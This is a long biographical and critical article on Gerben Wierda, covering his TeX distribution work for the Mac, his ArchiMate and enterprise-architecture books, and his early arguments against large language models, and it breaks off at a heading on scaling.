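# Gerben Wierda: enterprise architect, ArchiMate author and critic of generative AI

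## Education, Mac software and architecture posts, from about 1980

Gerben Wierda (born 1961) is a Dutch enterprise architect who has worked for the courts of the Netherlands and for APG, one of the country's big pension administrators. Other architects know him for two books and a blog, R&A IT Strategy & Architecture. After decades of work with large IT systems that were hard to change, he began writing on the blog in 2022 about generative AI, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and in particular about what he thinks it cannot do. Those posts drew readers from outside the profession. Some of his earliest readers were academics who wanted to typeset mathematics on a Mac.

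### What an enterprise architect does

Enterprise architecture is the discipline of overseeing how an organisation's business processes and IT systems fit together and change. The publisher's text for Wierda's second book, reproduced in *Gerben Wierda* on the Danish site EAPAD, dates the discipline to the 1980s, when organisations began to connect their computers in networks. By then, programs were already very complex for the fairly simple business needs they served. Once they started to depend on each other, a company also had to understand the whole collection, which usually nobody had designed as a whole.

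APG's recruitment page *IT architecture* distinguishes this work from ordinary software design. APG's solution architects look for the best design within IT systems, while its enterprise architects look across entire value streams, the full chains of work that deliver something to a customer, and sometimes beyond the company. APG has dozens of architects of both kinds and stresses that their decisions, such as whether to rely on one supplier or several, are difficult to reverse. In APG's *With one foot in the future, and one foot in the present*, Roland Gardeniers, an infrastructure architect at APG, compares the job to designing houses, where the client has preferences but the architect must also consider regulations and the neighbourhood. He notes that nobody wants an industrial estate in a street of villas.

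A lead architect heads this work for all or a large part of an organisation. The job varies between employers. In Utrecht University's *Lead Enterprise Architect*, the person in that post describes leading a team, turning the university leaders' plans into roadmaps and setting limits within which projects can move. The changes the post covers include replacing the university's core administrative software.

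The reform of Dutch pensions shows why organisations pay for such a role. Pension funds promised members a pension based on their pay and years of service under the old system. In the new one, each member has a personal share of capital that rises and falls with investment results. APG (2025) reported that it had moved two funds with many participants into the new system over the previous year and was on track to transfer three more. Its departing finance chief, Maarten Blacquière, called the transition the pension system's largest overhaul ever.

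In outline, moving one fund means converting every member's old entitlement into an amount of money on a fixed date. The system that holds employment histories has to supply correct data to the system that does the conversion. The investment side, which used to need only a total for the fund, now has to pass returns on to individual accounts. Payments, letters to members, the website and the regulator's reports all use the results. The transfer can go wrong even if each team builds its part properly, for instance because two systems have different records of whether somebody had already retired on the day of the change. An enterprise architect has to know about that dependency beforehand, work out which system must change first, and persuade project teams not to take shortcuts that will cause trouble when the next fund moves. It is unclear what part, if any, Wierda had in the pension transition,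 but his employer hires architects for this kind of problem.

### Physics, business school and a second-hand NeXT

Wierda took a master's degree in physics at the University of Groningen, where he probably arrived around 1980. The fullest account of these years is *Gerben Wierda* (Walden, 2006), an interview for the TeX Users Group, the association of people who use the typesetting system TeX. His dissertation was called "A search for resonant Bhabha-scattering in the MeV-region". In Bhabha scattering, an electron and its antiparticle, the positron, bounce off each other. If they do so unusually often at one energy, that resonance can be a sign of a short-lived particle.

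He wrote the dissertation in TeX, which the computer scientist Donald Knuth had created in the late 1970s. The author types plain text with commands in it, and TeX lays out the pages and handles formulas very well. Wierda mostly used LaTeX, a layer on top of TeX in which the author marks a line as, say, a heading and leaves its appearance to the program. He told Walden that this logical way of writing probably hooked him most. According to a biographical note, he had used LaTeX since 1986, so the dissertation probably dates from that year or a little later.

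After Groningen came an MBA at RSM Erasmus, the business school of the university in Rotterdam, and a start in the private sector, with employers and dates that the interview leaves out. His main computer for almost ten years was a NeXT Cube, made by the company that Steve Jobs founded after leaving Apple, which he bought unused but second-hand from an American university. NeXTStep, its operating system, was a form of Unix, and Wierda and a friend adapted several Unix programs to run on it, the Perl programming language among them. (The friend, he says, did most of the technical work.)

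By then Wierda was moving into management. He kept up such hobbies because he believed that managers need a feeling for the work of the people they manage, and that technical skills disappear without use. But he also thought that professionals' greater knowledge balances a manager's power over them, so some become uncertain and afraid if the manager knows nearly as much as they do.

One of Wierda's management posts was head of the forensic IT department at the Dutch forensic institute, the national laboratory that examines evidence for criminal cases. *Gerben Wierda*, a biography from Iasa Global, an association of IT architects, gives no date for the post. It lists the post after his judiciary job, and the list seems to run from latest to earliest. In 2006 Wierda said he had only recently moved from strategy and policy to architecture. Both facts suggest, but don't prove, that he worked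 in forensic IT before he worked for the courts.

### gwTeX and i-Installer

Wierda first reached a wide readership through spare-time work on TeX for the Mac. Around 2000 Apple was replacing its old operating system with Mac OS X, which descended from NeXTStep and was Unix underneath. TeX in daily use is a large set of programs, fonts and small supporting files that must all be installed in the right places. A ready-made set is called a distribution, and Wierda started from teTeX, which Thomas Esser maintained for Unix systems. To get teTeX onto a Mac, a user had to install Apple's developer tools, compile the source code and type commands into a terminal, which Wierda called "pretty alien to most Mac users".

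Wierda wanted TeX on his own PowerBook, so he first made a script that installed teTeX, together with patches that made the code compile. When he made it public, people asked for a version that did not require programming tools or the command line. He thought the request came from Dick Koch, a mathematician at the University of Oregon who wrote TeXShop, a popular Mac program for editing TeX documents. Wierda then wrote a simple graphical program that let users install or remove TeX and Ghostscript, a PostScript processor, and choose a paper size.

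The distribution grew as users told Wierda what was missing from teTeX and he added it. Other people suggested calling the result gwTeX. He later took the programs from TeX Live, a larger distribution, but kept teTeX for most of the supporting files. By 2007 gwTeX was based almost entirely on TeX Live, according to the TeX Users Group's *Brief History of gwTeX* (2007), which credits him with helping TeX users move seamlessly to Mac OS X.

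i-Installer was the program that put all this on a user's disk. Mac users were accustomed to installing software by dragging an icon into a folder, and Walden asked why that no longer sufficed. Wierda answered that tools such as Ghostscript often need supporting files in fixed places, and on a system with several users those places are protected, so that an installer needs an administrator's permission. One application could carry its own private TeX and still be draggable. But a TeX that several editors and the command line can share has to go into the system itself.

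The i-Installer home page describes how the program worked. Each piece of software came as an "i-Package", a folder that looked like a single file. i-Installer fetched the package's current table of contents from the internet, compared it with a checksum (a short code that changes if the file has changed) and then downloaded only the parts it needed for the job. To remove a program, for example, it fetched only the removal script. During installation it could use ordinary windows to ask the user questions, such as which languages TeX should support, and it could check for new versions in the background. Wierda wrote about the history of the design in TUGboat, the journal of the TeX Users Group, in 2005.

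His part was easy to overlook, since users mostly saw the editor. When TeXShop won an Apple Design Award in 2002, one subscriber to the Mac TeX mailing list guessed that the judges had been thinking of TeX and the editor together and had mistakenly left out Wierda's half. *TeXShop wins Apple Design Award* (Moore, 2002) includes the exchange, along with the news that Wierda's distribution would be on that summer's TeX Live CD-ROM. Koch evidently agreed, and split the winnings with Wierda, who told Walden it was the largest donation he ever received. Before Wierda's neighbourhood had fast internet, the uploads had at one point cost him $400 a month. Donations and a grant from the TeX Development Fund never covered his costs, but he thought he would have given up years earlier without them.

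He did the work alone and answered users by e-mail. To keep it manageable, he had a strict rule that if something in TeX was broken, he would almost never repair it himself but would try to persuade the original author to do so. This was slower at first, but a private repair has to be checked again whenever the original changes, and many repairs and new releases soon produce too many combinations to manage. He made an exception only for software that nobody maintained any longer.

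The rule depended on careful people upstream, and in 2006 Wierda lost the most important of them when Esser stopped maintaining teTeX. TeX Live, the obvious replacement, was larger and less strictly edited. As an example, Wierda told Walden that someone had renamed the Romanian hyphenation file from rohyph.tex to rohyphen.tex. Users with their own list of languages still had the old name in it, so they could repeatedly select Romanian during installation and still get a TeX without it. Wierda would have to make his scripts catch every such change or explain each one by e-mail. People who have looked after the systems of a court or a pension fund will recognise the problem of a sensible change in one place breaking something in another, without the person who made the change ever hearing of it.

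Wierda announced at the TeX Users Group's 2006 conference in Marrakesh that he would stop, and repeated it on the mailing list that November. Lowery (2006), replying on the list, quoted his reasons. Besides the end of teTeX and the changes in TeX Live, Wierda said that he expected his day job to take more time and energy, that he wanted to be a TeX user for a change, and that six years had been wonderful but enough. He ended e-mail support and continuous development on 1 January 2007, but went on maintaining the software for his own use and left the results available to others.

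The replies were warm. In *End of i-Installer/i-Packages support per 1/1/2007* (Séguin, 2006), a man who had returned to mathematics many years after graduate school wrote that without i-Installer his first LaTeX installation would probably have been a nightmare. Wendy McKay thanked Wierda on behalf of the working group for TeX on the Mac. The web address of the TeX Users Group's history of gwTeX connects it with a 2007 award, but the text contains no award citation. Wierda wrote on the i-Installer home page that the code was "not particularly good", a pilot project gone awry, and that he would rewrite it only if he won the lottery.

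### The courts and APG

Wierda's day job in 2006 was Lead Architect of the Judiciary, covering the IT of all the courts in the Netherlands, with roughly 10,000 employees. He told Walden that the job was a step back towards technical content, which made his technical hobbies less necessary. His start and end dates are uncertain. The interview also mentions a book he had been working on since 1995, with typesetting as the main distraction.

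He went from the courts to APG, which according to Iasa Global has about €500 billion in assets for roughly 5 million participants, in a country of some 18 million people. The assets belong to collective pension funds, which employees generally join through their work. APG invests the money for the funds and also handles their administration, recording what each participant has built up and paying the pensions. Its investment systems have to follow markets and trades, while its administration systems have to keep each person's record correct for decades. APG has since given the administrative side more of its own structure. APG (2026) announced that APG Pension Services now had a complete executive board, including a chief technology officer.

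Wierda's undated biographies give him different titles at APG. He was probably Lead Architect of APG Asset Management first, since two of them describe that post as past. One of these, on EAPAD, then lists him as "now" Team Coordinator Architecture and Design. The other, in BooksRun's *Mastering ArchiMate Edition 3.1*, lists him simply as Lead Architect at APG. Iasa Global's biography lists him as "lead architect SIS" without explaining the abbreviation.

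Iasa Global's biography mentions the third edition of his first book and BooksRun's accompanies the fourth, so the plain title of Lead Architect is probably the later of those two. The team coordinator's job is harder to place, but it most likely came between asset management and the plain title. Some of these may also be two descriptions of the same job. BooksRun's biography adds that Wierda oversaw the construction of one of the largest single models in the world in ArchiMate, a standard graphical language for drawing an organisation's business, applications and technology. The claim comes from the book's promotional text, but it does indicate the scale of his work.

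His position in 2026 is uncertain. Lead Architect at APG is his latest title known with any confidence, and he may have changed jobs or retired since. He was still writing about the profession in May 2025. Architecture & Governance Magazine's *Articles by Gerben Wierda* lists a piece from that month on why organisations find their IT ever harder to change, which gave his name but no employer or job title.

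## Two books on enterprise architecture, from 2011 onward

An enterprise architect who wants to know whether changing one pension system will disrupt another needs a record of which systems exist and what depends on them. Home-made diagrams are poor records because an arrow may mean "sends data to" in one drawing and "comes before" in the next. The very large model whose construction Wierda oversaw uses ArchiMate, a language that gives each shape and line a fixed meaning. Lankhorst (2026), who managed the project that created it, writes in *How the ArchiMate® Modeling Language Became a Global Standard* that ArchiMate began in 2002 as a Dutch applied research project. The Open Group, a technology consortium, later adopted it as a standard.

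### A change of address in ArchiMate

Suppose a participant in a pension fund moves house and phones the administrator, where a clerk types the new address into a program. A small model of this in ArchiMate 3.2 needs six elements and five relations.

| From | Relation | To | In plain words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk (business actor) | assignment | Change address (business process) | The clerk does this work |
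| Change address (business process) | serving | Participant (business actor) | The participant benefits from it |
| Update record (application service) | serving | Change address (business process) | The work depends on this service |
| Administration system (application component) | realisation | Update record (application service) | This program provides the service |
| Server (node) | serving | Administration system (application component) | The program runs on this machine |

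The elements belong to three layers: business (people and their work), application (programs and what they offer) and technology (machines). To find out who will notice if the server goes down, the architect starts at the bottom of the table and follows the relations upward from the server to the program, the service, the clerk's process and the participant. In a real model, the same server might also support payments and letters, which the architect would find the same way.

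The application service separates what a program offers from how it works inside. It can look superfluous, since the clerk really uses the program, but if the administrator buys a new program that realises the same service, the process above it can stay the same. The Open Group's *ArchiMate® 3.0 Specification* (2016) treats such links between layers as the language's way of addressing a central issue in EA, matching an organisation's business with its IT.

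The layers cause trouble when the participant changes the address on a website without a clerk. A program in the application layer then does the work of a person in the business layer. Wierda ran into this with a diagram in which a robot replaced a human order entry clerk. In Tetradian's blog post *On modelling ‘self-service’ with Archimate* (2015), the architect Tom Graves points out that the robot directly replaced a business role, which the usual frameworks did not allow an application to do, so the robot was in both layers and in neither. Graves adds that Wierda had spotted the problem straight away.

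### Mastering ArchiMate

"Mastering ArchiMate" is mostly about the decisions a beginner still faces after reading the official specification, which defines the elements and relations and gives examples of each. These decisions include how much detail to show and which of several permitted drawings will stay readable when the model is a hundred times larger. The book introduces the language, discusses what makes modelling successful, and then presents many patterns, which are small ready-made models for recurring situations. According to BooksRun's description, the patterns include business processes, infrastructure, risk, security, and the running and maintenance of applications. Wierda also explains subjects that readers may not know, so someone who has never worked in security can follow the security patterns.

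The third edition updated the book to the version of ArchiMate then current. The fourth was called Edition 3.1, and from then on the edition numbers matched those of the standard. Edition 3.2 followed as a PDF, probably around the end of 2024. A free excerpt contains the entire description of the language and a short primer on BPMN, a notation for drawing the steps of a business process.

Wierda publishes both books himself under the imprint R&A, which is also the name of his blog. He uses the same name for what he calls his extracurricular activities, mostly writing with a little training and consultancy. The blog combines two older sites, masteringarchimate.com and enterprisechess.com, one for each book.

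He also gives away overview sheets of ArchiMate in English and at least five other languages, translated by volunteers. In 2020 and 2021 he wrote software to draw the sheets and the book's diagrams, because his modelling tool could not use the book's typeface. *Free ArchiMate 3.2 Overview PDFs in multiple languages* describes about 6,000 lines of code in two programming languages, built around a modern descendant of TeX. The software cuts small gaps in a line where another line crosses over it, and ends each line on the actual outline of a shape. The cogwheels in one tool's standard equipment icon could not have turned, so he redrew them with nine and six teeth. He admits the project got out of hand, but like his earlier technical hobbies, it keeps his skills in use so he can still have useful discussions with engineers.

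The book has become a standard text in its small field. The makers of Archi, a modelling tool, announced the third edition on their site and called it required reading for newcomers to the language. A teaching manual on the Politecnico di Milano site refers students throughout to two texts it describes as fundamental, the official specification and Wierda's book.

### ArchiMate NEXT and version 4

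In mid-2025 The Open Group published a draft of the next version, called ArchiMate NEXT. It loosened the division into business, application and technology, which practitioners shorten to BAT. According to *From ArchiMate 3.2 to Next*, a summary by the modelling software vendor Visual Paradigm, the draft moved many elements into a "Common Domain" that belongs to no single layer. It also removed composition, the relation for a part that belongs to one whole, and left modellers to use the looser aggregation relation instead.

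Wierda responded with three posts. The first, "ArchiMate NEXT drops BAT. Now What?", covers the loss of the layers and some of their history. The other two concern things that the draft left alone. One is the separation of outside from inside, which he calls ArchiMate's second essential property. In the address model, that is the line between "Update record" and the program behind it. The other is the difference between stories and maps, presumably between a diagram that follows events in order and one that lays out everything there is. Wierda thought that both perhaps should have changed, even though he was selling a manual for version 3.2.

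The Open Group released ArchiMate 4 on 27 April 2026, stressing continuity and a smooth transition for existing users. Lankhorst (2026), who has managed the language's development from the start, calls it the first major update in a decade. It reduces the concepts from 60 to 42 and keeps the draft's largest change, merging the separate kinds of behaviour in each layer into the Common Domain. A modeller can now draw the clerk's work as a process and the program's offer as a service without first deciding which layer each belongs to, which should make the robot of 2015 easier to place. Edition 3.2 of "Mastering ArchiMate" now describes the previous version of the language.

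### The case against orthodox EA

"Chess and the Art of Enterprise Architecture" is about how an organisation should choose its next system, which a model of what it already has does not settle. Wierda began the book in 2010 because EA seemed to him ineffective and its standard advice impractical. He shelved the manuscript in 2011 when he was offered a post as lead architect, almost certainly at APG Asset Management, with the chance to set up an EA practice based on his own ideas. He had to build a team and win people over in what he remembers as a high-strung and very complex environment. By 2014 he had learned much about what worked and about hurdles he had not expected. He then changed jobs and finished the book, which appeared in January 2015.

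Wierda criticises what he calls orthodox EA, the standard practice of designing a future state and using principles to steer projects towards it. Washington State has a version of this practice in law. Under the statute, quoted in the state OCIO's *Enterprise Architecture*, EA creates and improves "the key principles and models that describe the enterprise's future state". Version 3.2 of the Open Group's ArchiMate specification also had symbols for the practice, including "plateaus", which are stable states of the architecture over some period, and "gaps", which are the differences between two plateaus.

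Wierda objects to the future state partly because architectural choices outlast business goals. In *Beyond Chess and the Art of Enterprise Architecture (Part Two)*, he estimates that an architectural choice lasts 15 to 20 years and a business goal perhaps four, so a system designed around today's strategy will also serve three or four later ones that nobody has thought of yet. A distant goal also gives little help with current decisions, because many different choices now are compatible with the same picture of the organisation in ten years. In *Beyond Chess and the Art of Enterprise Architecture*, Wierda compares this with a chess grandmaster, who looks for the next move that opens opportunities or makes the position more robust, rather than working backwards from the desired final position. The grandmaster works towards a definite end only when that end is in sight.

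Orthodox architects also tend to say that details are not important at their level. Wierda thinks small problems trip organisations up more than large ones do, much as one pawn can decide a chess game. No architect can know every detail, so the skill is to recognise the few that matter. According to research he cites, an average chess position offers about three good moves. Good amateurs find two of them and mistake some bad moves for good ones, while the best players find all three. From this he concludes that architects need real insight into technology, and that a lead architect should understand its technical details the way a chief legal counsel understands the law.

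### Seven points ahead and checkmated

His argument against architecture principles also starts from chess. Beginners learn that a queen is worth nine points, a rook five, a bishop or knight three and a pawn one. Their rule is to accept any exchange that wins more points than it loses.

An old trap called Légal's mate shows how the rule can fail. Black's bishop attacks a white knight that stands in front of the white queen. White captures a pawn with the knight anyway, which lets the bishop take the queen. By the rule Black should take, since the queen is worth nine points and Black risks only a three-point bishop. But White then captures a second pawn with a bishop and gives check, the black king moves to the only square it can, and White's other knight delivers mate, even though Black has won nine points and lost only two. Had Black captured the knight instead, White would have taken the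 bishop, and the game would have continued with Black only one pawn down.

The rule describes winners accurately, since they usually finish with more material. But they often have it because they had already reached a strong position, in which captures became possible. A player who goes straight for captures may never reach such a position. Wierda says that architecture principles are mostly "desired outcomes" of the same kind. A pension administrator, for example, might adopt the principle "buy standard software rather than build". Well-run organisations may have little home-made software, but if no available package can handle the fund's rules, the administrator has to alter the one it buys and recheck those alterations at every new release. Wierda avoided this trouble with TeX by refusing to make private repairs.

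Principles normally come with the instruction to comply or explain, which seems to allow for such cases. Wierda calls the instruction toxic because a project that follows the principle counts as good by definition and has nothing to justify, while one that departs from it has to make a case, often to people who haven't mastered the subject. This objection is harder to answer than his other one, that the instruction contradicts itself because something good by definition should not need an "or". Many sensible rules hold until somebody shows a reason against them, and the chess piece values help most beginners more than they hurt.

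### Boards, consent and uncertainty

Wierda wants the right people to discuss each important design choice at the right time, instead of relying on a plan and a rulebook. Every team sends a member to a first board of peers, with further boards above it. The boards discuss actual designs, so their members must be able to follow a technical discussion. Together the members form what he calls a "virtual architect" for a landscape that no single person can know.

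He adds two sets of checks and balances. Designers from other domains examine each design, and architects have a say when the organisation decides which work comes first. He thinks the second is necessary because neither customers nor regulators press a company to have good architecture. Central architects look after the whole landscape and make recommendations but not decisions, while architects inside a project defend its interests. Wierda wanted to avoid two familiar set-ups. In one, a central group writes large reference architectures that nobody uses. In the other, all architects sit in a central design office, so a project is responsible for a change but not for its design.

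Boards of this kind could argue indefinitely. Wierda's remedy is to end a discussion by asking people whether they can live with the choice, which is a lower bar than asking whether they agree. He had worked this way for some time before a reader told him it was called consent-based decision making.

In Wierda's approach, architects still think about the future, but they focus on events that are both unpredictable and important to the organisation. They keep a list of these events and use it to decide where the systems must stay flexible. A pension administrator, for example, cannot know whether a large client fund will leave or whether parliament will change the retirement rules again, but it can decide which of these events its systems should be able to absorb. Wierda accepts ordinary forecasts where they work, as with demographics, or with containers, a way of packaging software that he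 says informed people could see coming in 2016. By 2023 he had added a separate aim, strategic agility, which is the ability to change strategy later.

Wierda acknowledged a weakness in his method. It was developed in projects that began with a written design, which reviewers could check. Teams that change their software continuously have no such initial design, and he wrote in 2023 that it was hard to say when the checks should take place. He also feared that organisations would spend too long discussing issues.

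### How well the argument holds

The evidence for all this comes mainly from Wierda's own work. Three years of building a practice under pressure is better evidence than theory, but he was judging his own design, and he does not compare it with a similar organisation that used the orthodox approach. His most striking case is a project costing 150 million euros that failed completely, mostly, he says, because people followed a very popular principle when they should not have. Large IT projects rarely fail for one reason, and because he names neither the project nor the principle, outsiders cannot check whether this one did.

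Wierda says that the best chess players think no further ahead than good amateurs and differ only in recognition. He gives no source, but the claim resembles the findings of Adriaan de Groot, a Dutch psychologist who in the 1940s had grandmasters and weaker players think aloud over the same positions. Later studies dispute those findings. Guillermo Campitelli and Fernand Gobet reported in 2004 that skilled players search more and deeper when a position calls for it. Recognition still matters, since it guides which lines a player calculates. But if experts also look further ahead, the analogy gives less support to the advice to stay in the present. Strong players also choose endgames they would like to reach and trade pieces accordingly, which is somewhat like having a future state.

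TOGAF, The Open Group's framework and the most widely used in EA, has architects describe the present and the target, list the gaps and plan the work between them. A defender would say that critics caricature it, because the cycle repeats and the target can change each time, so an organisation that treats its first target as fixed is using the framework badly. Wierda had often heard this reply. He answered that nobody had made the approach work in more than thirty years, so the fault was probably not with the organisations using it.

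The defender has a better argument about coordination. Proper and Greefhorst argue in *Principles in an enterprise architecture context* (2011) that governing a change requires a clear goal and a picture of both the current state and the desired future states, with principles as the key means of keeping direction. Without them, thirty teams could each make a sensible local choice and end up with thirty incompatible systems. The Dutch pension reform supports this argument, because the law fixed the end state and administrators had to plan backwards from it. Wierda can treat the reform as a game whose end is in sight, but this concedes more than he suggests, because organisations spend heavily on architects in big programmes with a legal deadline. A defender might also object that the manifesto closing the case in Wierda's book, which includes "design skills over design principles", is itself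 a list of principles.

Opinion in the profession has moved some way towards Wierda since 2015. In *The Future of Future-State Architectures* (2026), the research firm Gartner accepts that a future state treated as a rigid destination no longer suits most organisations, but would still use one to set guardrails within which an organisation can move fast. Gartner therefore agrees with his first thesis but keeps something close to what he attacks in the second. His complaint about ineffectiveness also has some support. Forrester, another research firm, found that only 35% of digital and IT professionals in 2023 said architects add value. It reported in February 2026 that this had since turned around, and credited architects who had stopped perfecting abstract models and started solving business problems. Neither firm tested Wierda's boards or his consent rule.

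The best record of how practitioners read the book comes from Itana, a group of IT architects at universities, which chose it for a book club in 2016. More than 30 members in eight time zones expressed interest, and 10 to 15 took part actively. The club held calls on the chapters and a discussion with Wierda. In its slides, Itana (2016) reported lots of positive feedback and really good discussions, but that may be praise for the club as much as for the book, and a follow-up survey was still to come. Itana listed the lack of empirical proof that EA methods or frameworks work as one of the book's basic tenets, which applies equally to Wierda's own approach. It also noted that his approach had not always been easy or a complete success. The first hurdle it listed was commitment from the board, without which people would debate whether the architects should have a role at all and never get to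 the architects' recommendations.

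## From complex IT to the limits of AI, 2022 to 2023

### Mental automation

In a blog post of 24 October 2022, "On the Psychology of Architecture and the Architecture of Psychology", Wierda asked how people come to be convinced. Advisers have to convince people as well as know their subject, and good designs will not win over a board that doubts the value of architecture. In *Welcome to R&A*, Wierda writes that human intelligence is mostly "mental automation". It is fast and uses little energy, but its results are quick and dirty, and like all automation it is hard to change.

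In the second of his "Beyond Chess" articles, Wierda argued from psychological research that convictions shape what people observe and remember far more than the reverse, although most people think they observe, analyse and then form a conviction. He thinks convictions have to be stable because people could not otherwise act fast or cooperate in groups. In his view, everybody therefore ignores inconvenient facts, and conspiracy theorists are "simply human". He concluded that for architects, a seat at the right table probably matters more than the best argument, since trust comes from regular contact.

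Research on confirmation bias broadly supports him, though he names no studies in the article and facts change people's minds more than he allows. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in 2024 that a short conversation with GPT-4 Turbo about the evidence reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory of their choice by about 20% on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. GPT-4 Turbo is a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on large amounts of text to generate more text.

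### A "dead end" in Computable

OpenAI released ChatGPT five weeks after Wierda's post. On 28 December, a columnist in the Dutch IT magazine Computable (2022) saw a new spring for AI. Wierda took the opposite view in his first known article on ChatGPT, also in Computable, which may have been a reply. The article is undated, but he mentions that the programmers' site Stack Overflow had banned ChatGPT's answers, which happened in early December, and does not mention GPT-4, which came out in March 2023.

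Wierda was writing about generative AI by the turn of the year. In May 2024 he said he had studied the foundations of LLMs about a year earlier, so he reached his first verdict before doing most of that work. He did have some background as a former technician at BSO/Language Technology, which he described to Computable's readers as a Dutch pioneer in using statistical methods.

He compared ChatGPT to the word suggestions on a phone. When he kept accepting his phone's most likely next word, he got a long Dutch sentence that made no sense. After "hele" the phone suggested "tijd", because "de hele tijd" (the whole time) is common, and after "tijd" it suggested "en", because "tijd en zin" (time and inclination) is common too. He wrote that ChatGPT works the same way with far more data and statistics, so its sentences are well formed and usually fit the question, but that does not make them reliable.

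Wierda also claimed that there was no reason at all to think more data would improve ChatGPT, because its lack of intelligence was mostly built into the design. He called it as much a dead end as the techniques IBM's computer used to beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s. He thought that combining it with older, rule-based AI might still improve it substantially, but would certainly not produce general intelligence. He expected swindlers and dictators to be among the first to benefit, by drowning reliable information in nonsense that is hard to recognise.

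A reader named Jack objected in the comments that OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT on people's judgements of its answers. He argued that this added knowledge rather than raw data, so there was every reason to expect improvement. The objection was a good one, since much of the later progress did come from training of that general kind. Jack also suspected that Wierda wrote the article out of frustration as a former language technologist. Wierda replied that inferring frustration from an old job showed how people's convictions steer their analysis.

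He used the same theory to explain the excitement about ChatGPT. People take fluent language as a quick sign of intelligence, so a machine that produces it fools them easily. The real issue, he wrote, was that humans are not very intelligent. The theory may well explain why somebody would overrate a chatbot, but it cannot show that a particular person has done so, and it applies equally to people convinced that the machine is a dead end.

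### The complexity crunch

Architecture & Governance published the second "Beyond Chess" article on 27 February 2023. In it, Wierda tried to explain why IT is hard to change, which he had always taken as given.

His starting point is that digital machines manipulate whole numbers, ultimately only zeros and ones, by the rules of logic. Two plus two is four everywhere and at all times. That makes logic perfectly reliable, and people have used it to build enormous systems.

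The same logic makes those systems brittle. An operation gives a reliable result only when its input is exactly right, so a change in one place can break something in another. Programmers met this problem in the 1960s as their programs grew, and they have mostly fought it with abstraction. They hide the inside of a part behind a fixed service, like "Update record" in the address model.

Wierda thinks abstraction makes further growth possible but never isolates the parts completely. Suppose a pension administrator's systems record everyone as married or unmarried, and parliament then introduces registered partnership, as the Dutch parliament did in the 1990s. The service that supplies a person's marital status can keep running without a fault. But the programs that calculate a surviving partner's pension, write the letters and report to the tax office all handle only two possibilities, and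 somebody has to find and change each one. Wierda calls systems that are technically separate but still depend on each other's meaning "loosely coupled (logical) spaghetti".

As these dependencies accumulate, adding a new system stays fairly easy but changing an old one gets harder, and organisations mistake the ease of adding systems for ease of changing them. Replacing a key system can take a large organisation many years. Politicians can change a policy overnight and then wait years for the IT to support it. Larger IT landscapes also give attackers more ways in, and the extra security and compliance work slows change further. Wierda calls the end of this process the complexity crunch. He describes agile working, in which small teams change their software continuously, as "flexible humans adapting to inflexible IT".

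His answer at board level is strategic agility, which means keeping later changes of strategy possible. He sometimes tells people, only partly joking, that a company's current business strategy does not really interest him. He admits that strategic agility is hard to sell, because top managers have to spend money so that their successors can "kill your darlings".

Meir Lehman, a computer scientist who studied the growth of IBM's software, had reached a similar conclusion in the 1970s. He held that a program in use has to keep changing and grows more complex unless somebody works to reduce the complexity. Wierda goes further and calls the difficulty an unavoidable result of size. Yet Rachel Potvin and Josh Levenberg reported in 2016 that Google's engineers and automatic tools made about 40,000 changes each working day to a shared codebase of about two billion lines. Google owns that code and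 can test all of it together, while a pension administrator depends on suppliers, old records and the law. Size alone therefore does not determine how fast an organisation can change, and money and discipline can postpone the crunch for a long time.

Wierda also says that mathematically proving a program correct, as the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had hoped would be possible, turned out to be undoable. That is too strong, because researchers completed such a proof in 2009 for seL4, the core of an operating system, and AI has since made these proofs much quicker to write. But his deeper reason still holds. A proof can show that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification suits the people and laws it is meant for. In the marriage example, the specification had gone out of date.

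He presents the crunch as the opposite of the singularity, the moment when machines would begin to improve themselves faster than people could follow. He wrote that people no longer talked much about the singularity because the world was heading the other way. GPT-4 came out two weeks later, and the talk soon returned. The two ideas concern different things. A bank may find its payment systems ever harder to replace while an AI company trains a better model from scratch, because the company does not have to preserve the old model's behaviour in thousands of connected programs.

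### Whole numbers and real numbers

Wierda then makes a more fundamental argument, which is meant to cover AI as well. Digital computers work with integers, but he says the world requires real numbers, which include all the values on a continuous line, and that mathematics shows integers cannot express them. His motto since the 1990s has been "The world is not Q, it is R", a pun on the mathematical symbols for the rational numbers (fractions of integers) and the real numbers. He concludes that no amount of scaling can overcome the handicap of being digital. That would take analog or quantum computers, which he considers unrealistic for now.

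The mathematics is right. Georg Cantor proved in the 1870s that no list, even an infinite one, can contain every real number. A computer stores everything as finite strings of bits, and all such strings can be listed, so most real numbers have no exact digital form.

The weak step is the claim that acting in the world requires them. The usual 64-bit format for numbers in a computer can store the distance from the Earth to the Sun, about 150 million kilometres, to within 0.02 millimetres. Each extra bit halves the error, so an engineer who needs more precision can add bits. No measurement has ever produced infinitely many digits.

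Analog systems do not have infinite precision either, because they are noisy. A voltage could in principle take any value between zero and one, but if random jitter moves it by a hundredth, nobody can use it to distinguish a million values. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed that a signal of power *S* can carry at most ½ log₂(1 + *S*/*N*) bits per measurement, where *N* is the power of the standard kind of random noise. If the signal has a thousand times the power of the noise, the limit is about 5 bits, which a digital machine can store easily.

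Brains are noisy too. Thomas Bartol and colleagues estimated in 2015 that the connections between neurons in a rat's hippocampus come in about 26 distinguishable sizes, or 4.7 bits each. This doesn't measure a brain's total capacity, which also depends on its many connections, timing and chemistry. But it is hard to see how a brain could use the endless digits of a real number when its parts vary this much.

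A mathematical version of Wierda's idea does work. Hava Siegelmann showed in 1995 that an idealised neural network using infinitely precise real numbers could compute things no digital computer can. In 1998, Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen showed that realistic noise removes this advantage and leaves such a network weaker than an ideal digital computer. Quantum computers would not support the argument either, because a digital computer can simulate one in principle, though for some tasks it would be hopelessly slow.

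Speed is a better reason to doubt digital AI. Regan, in *Human-Computer Complementarity*, describes the Church–Turing thesis as the claim that a machine can emulate any consistent human decision-making, and adds that Alan Turing phrased it without regard to the limits of computation. A digital imitation of a mind could be possible and still cost too much to run. But that is an engineering problem that cheaper computing can solve, whereas Wierda claimed that no amount of scaling would help.

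The practice of building LLMs also counts against his argument. If a lack of precision held the models back, engineers would want more bits for each of a model's internal numbers, but they have moved to fewer. Tim Dettmers and Luke Zettlemoyer found in 2023 that, for a fixed amount of memory, running a larger model with 4 bits per number was nearly always best.

### The scaling prediction

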